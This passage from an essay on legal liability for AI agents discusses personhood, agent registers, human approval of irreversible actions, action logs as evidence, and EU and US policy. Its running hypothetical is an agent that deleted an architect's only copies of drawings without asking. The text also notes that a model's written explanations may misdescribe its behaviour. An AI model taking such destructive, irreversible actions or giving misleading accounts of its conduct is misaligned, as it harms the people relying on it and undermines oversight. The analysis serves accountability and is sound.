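Legal history supports requiring a human who can be held responsible. In a 2026 paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist and lawyer Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling AI agents. Rajagopalan writes that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. These legal persons include Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and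 rivers. An AI agent reverses this arrangement because it acts without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human in the responsible position.

A register could at least record who that human or company is. The EU has a limited one under its AI Act, which requires the provider of a system for certain high-risk uses to enter itself and the system in a database before selling it, even if the provider has concluded that the system is not high-risk. Blycha and colleagues point out that the database records only that a system exists and who provides it. The architect would also need to know who was running the agent and what it had permission to access.

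Their own scheme would record both. Its basic form gives each agent a unique identifier, and its standard form also lists the agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy. The responsible person signs documents that define the agent's authority, and software checks each action against them beforehand. Such a check might have stopped the agent before it deleted anything. The scheme offers deployers legal protections to encourage them to register, but a legislature would have to make sure that these did not include a release from liability.

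*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two things a register might do. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's actions to a human principal, and "thick" identity picks out the agent itself, so that the law can give it incentives of its own. The paper proposes to supply both through an "A-corp", a company that exists as a legal fiction. Thin identity matters more to a victim, because the human principal is the one with money. The paper predicts that few people would adopt the arrangement unless the law required it. That seems right for any register, since a deployer who plans to behave badly will not sign up voluntarily.

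AI Frontiers suggests adding "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave after their release. These could change the outcome of a negligence case. AB 316 still lets defendants argue that they had no reason to expect the harm, but published figures would often undermine that defence. If the card for the freight company's agent had shown that it deleted the wrong files once in every 10,000 tasks, the company could hardly say that the loss was unforeseeable.

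Naming a human who controls an AI agent is useful only to the extent that the person really controls it. If an agent carries out 200,000 tasks a year, spending thirty seconds checking each one would take about 1,670 hours, which is close to a full-time job. No company with a thousand agents would do that much checking, and the named person would end up approving whatever appeared on the screen. But if 1% of the tasks delete something, checking only those takes about 17 hours a year. A rule requiring human approval for actions nobody can undo would add little work and would have saved the drawings.

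Without that authority, the named supervisor becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a decision made elsewhere. Naming a supervisor also doesn't ensure that victims are compensated. Someone earning $60,000 a year cannot cover a $10 million crash, so the company must remain liable too.

An agent's log can show which files it opened, what permission it used and what it deleted, and a court can check much of that against records on other computers. The agent's written reasons are less reliable, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its behaviour. If a law required only readable explanations, companies might be able to give a jury a fluent but misleading account. Records of actions and permissions deserve more weight, and companies should have to keep them at least until the victim's deadline to sue has passed.

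### An AI system's behaviour as evidence about people

Once the records exist, a court has to decide what they prove about anyone at the company. Mukherjee and Chang offer a method they call Operational Agency, in which the court examines three features of an AI system's behaviour and treats each as a stand-in for something courts normally look for in a person. The examples in the last column apply the method to the architect's case.

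| Feature of the AI system | What it stands in for | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of goals | Intent | The agent looked for the largest folders because the company had told it to cut storage costs |
| Prediction of consequences | Foresight | The agent noted that no other copy existed before it deleted the drawings |
| Safety design | Standard of care | Nobody had set the agent to ask before deleting |

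Mukherjee and Chang call the method a "permeable" fiction because the court looks through the system to the human choices behind it. They would draw those choices as a graph. In this case, the graph would link the employee's instruction, the freight company's permissions, the developer's update and any later fine-tuning to what the agent did, and the court would divide the blame along those links. Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to five kinds of case, including a crash by a self-driving car, biased hiring, and pricing software that forms a cartel.

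One of the doctrines they draw on is innocent agency. A man who sends an unsuspecting child to deliver poison is as guilty as if he had delivered it himself. The comparison fits a company that deliberately used software to cause harm, but it fits the freight company less well because nobody there wanted to destroy the drawings.

The three features are not equally good evidence. Safety design reveals human choices directly, because some person decided whether the agent had to ask. Prediction is weaker evidence, because the agent may have worked out that the drawings were the only copies when nobody at the company knew. The agent's prediction becomes relevant if ordinary testing would have revealed that it noticed such things and deleted the files anyway. Mukherjee and Chang also intend the method to protect companies, so one with a careful safety design could use the same graph to show that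 the fault lay elsewhere. That seems fair, provided that victims can see the same records as the company.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could often have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal and withdrew it later that year.

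*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), summarising Baeyaert, cites this withdrawal and the end of the electronic persons idea as signs that governments are reluctant to give AI legal status. Dropping electronic persons helped victims by removing a way companies might have avoided liability, but withdrawing the directive hurt them. The directive would have made companies easier to sue, and it gave AI no legal status. The new Product Liability Directive has similar rules on evidence but does not cover lost business files, so an architect in the EU who sued for negligence would have to rely on what her own country's courts allowed.

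### Liability as American AI policy

The Trump administration favors lawsuits over new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. The president has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force declared that companies must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It did not specify the consequences for companies that don't.

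This policy needs clear liability law, but the law is unclear. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and few precedents show how careful a developer has to be. Both the developer and the deployer shape what a model does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. The uncertainty hurts victims most when the defendants successfully blame each other. The architect can be compensated however a court divides the fault, provided she can collect from either company. She gets nothing if the developer shows that the freight company's settings caused the loss and the freight company shows that nobody could have expected it.

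Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would divide responsibility for AI harm differently. The AI LEAD Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they had substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act, from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, leaving more of the responsibility with those professionals. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical information about their systems. Both bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

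Congress could also pre-empt, or override, state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states have kept legislating. But James Comer's letter to Delaware's governor shows that some members of Congress are still considering federal limits.

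Broad federal pre-emption of state AI rules could abolish the lawsuits that Bessent and Sacks recommend, because negligence and product liability are mostly state law. Congress could avoid this by exempting laws that apply to everyone. That would preserve the architect's negligence claim, but pre-emption might still override AB 316 and the personhood bans because they single out AI. Losing AB 316 would make little difference to her while courts keep rejecting the autonomy defence, but without a state rule on compulsory insurance or developers' capital, she could lose the whole $400,000.

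| Personhood claim | Rule that answers it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The system is a separate legal entity | Bans on AI personhood; liability added up across entities under common control | The bans miss companies that software runs, and owners can hide their control |
| The system acted by itself | AB 316; vicarious liability for AI agents | A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and vicarious liability does not yet cover software |
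| The system learned the behaviour by itself | Developer liability for model defects, backed by capital or insurance | Victims must still prove a defect, and regulators cannot easily measure rare ones |
| The system or its output has rights | Bans on AI personhood, for rights of the system itself | Companies can rely on their own or their users' freedom of speech |
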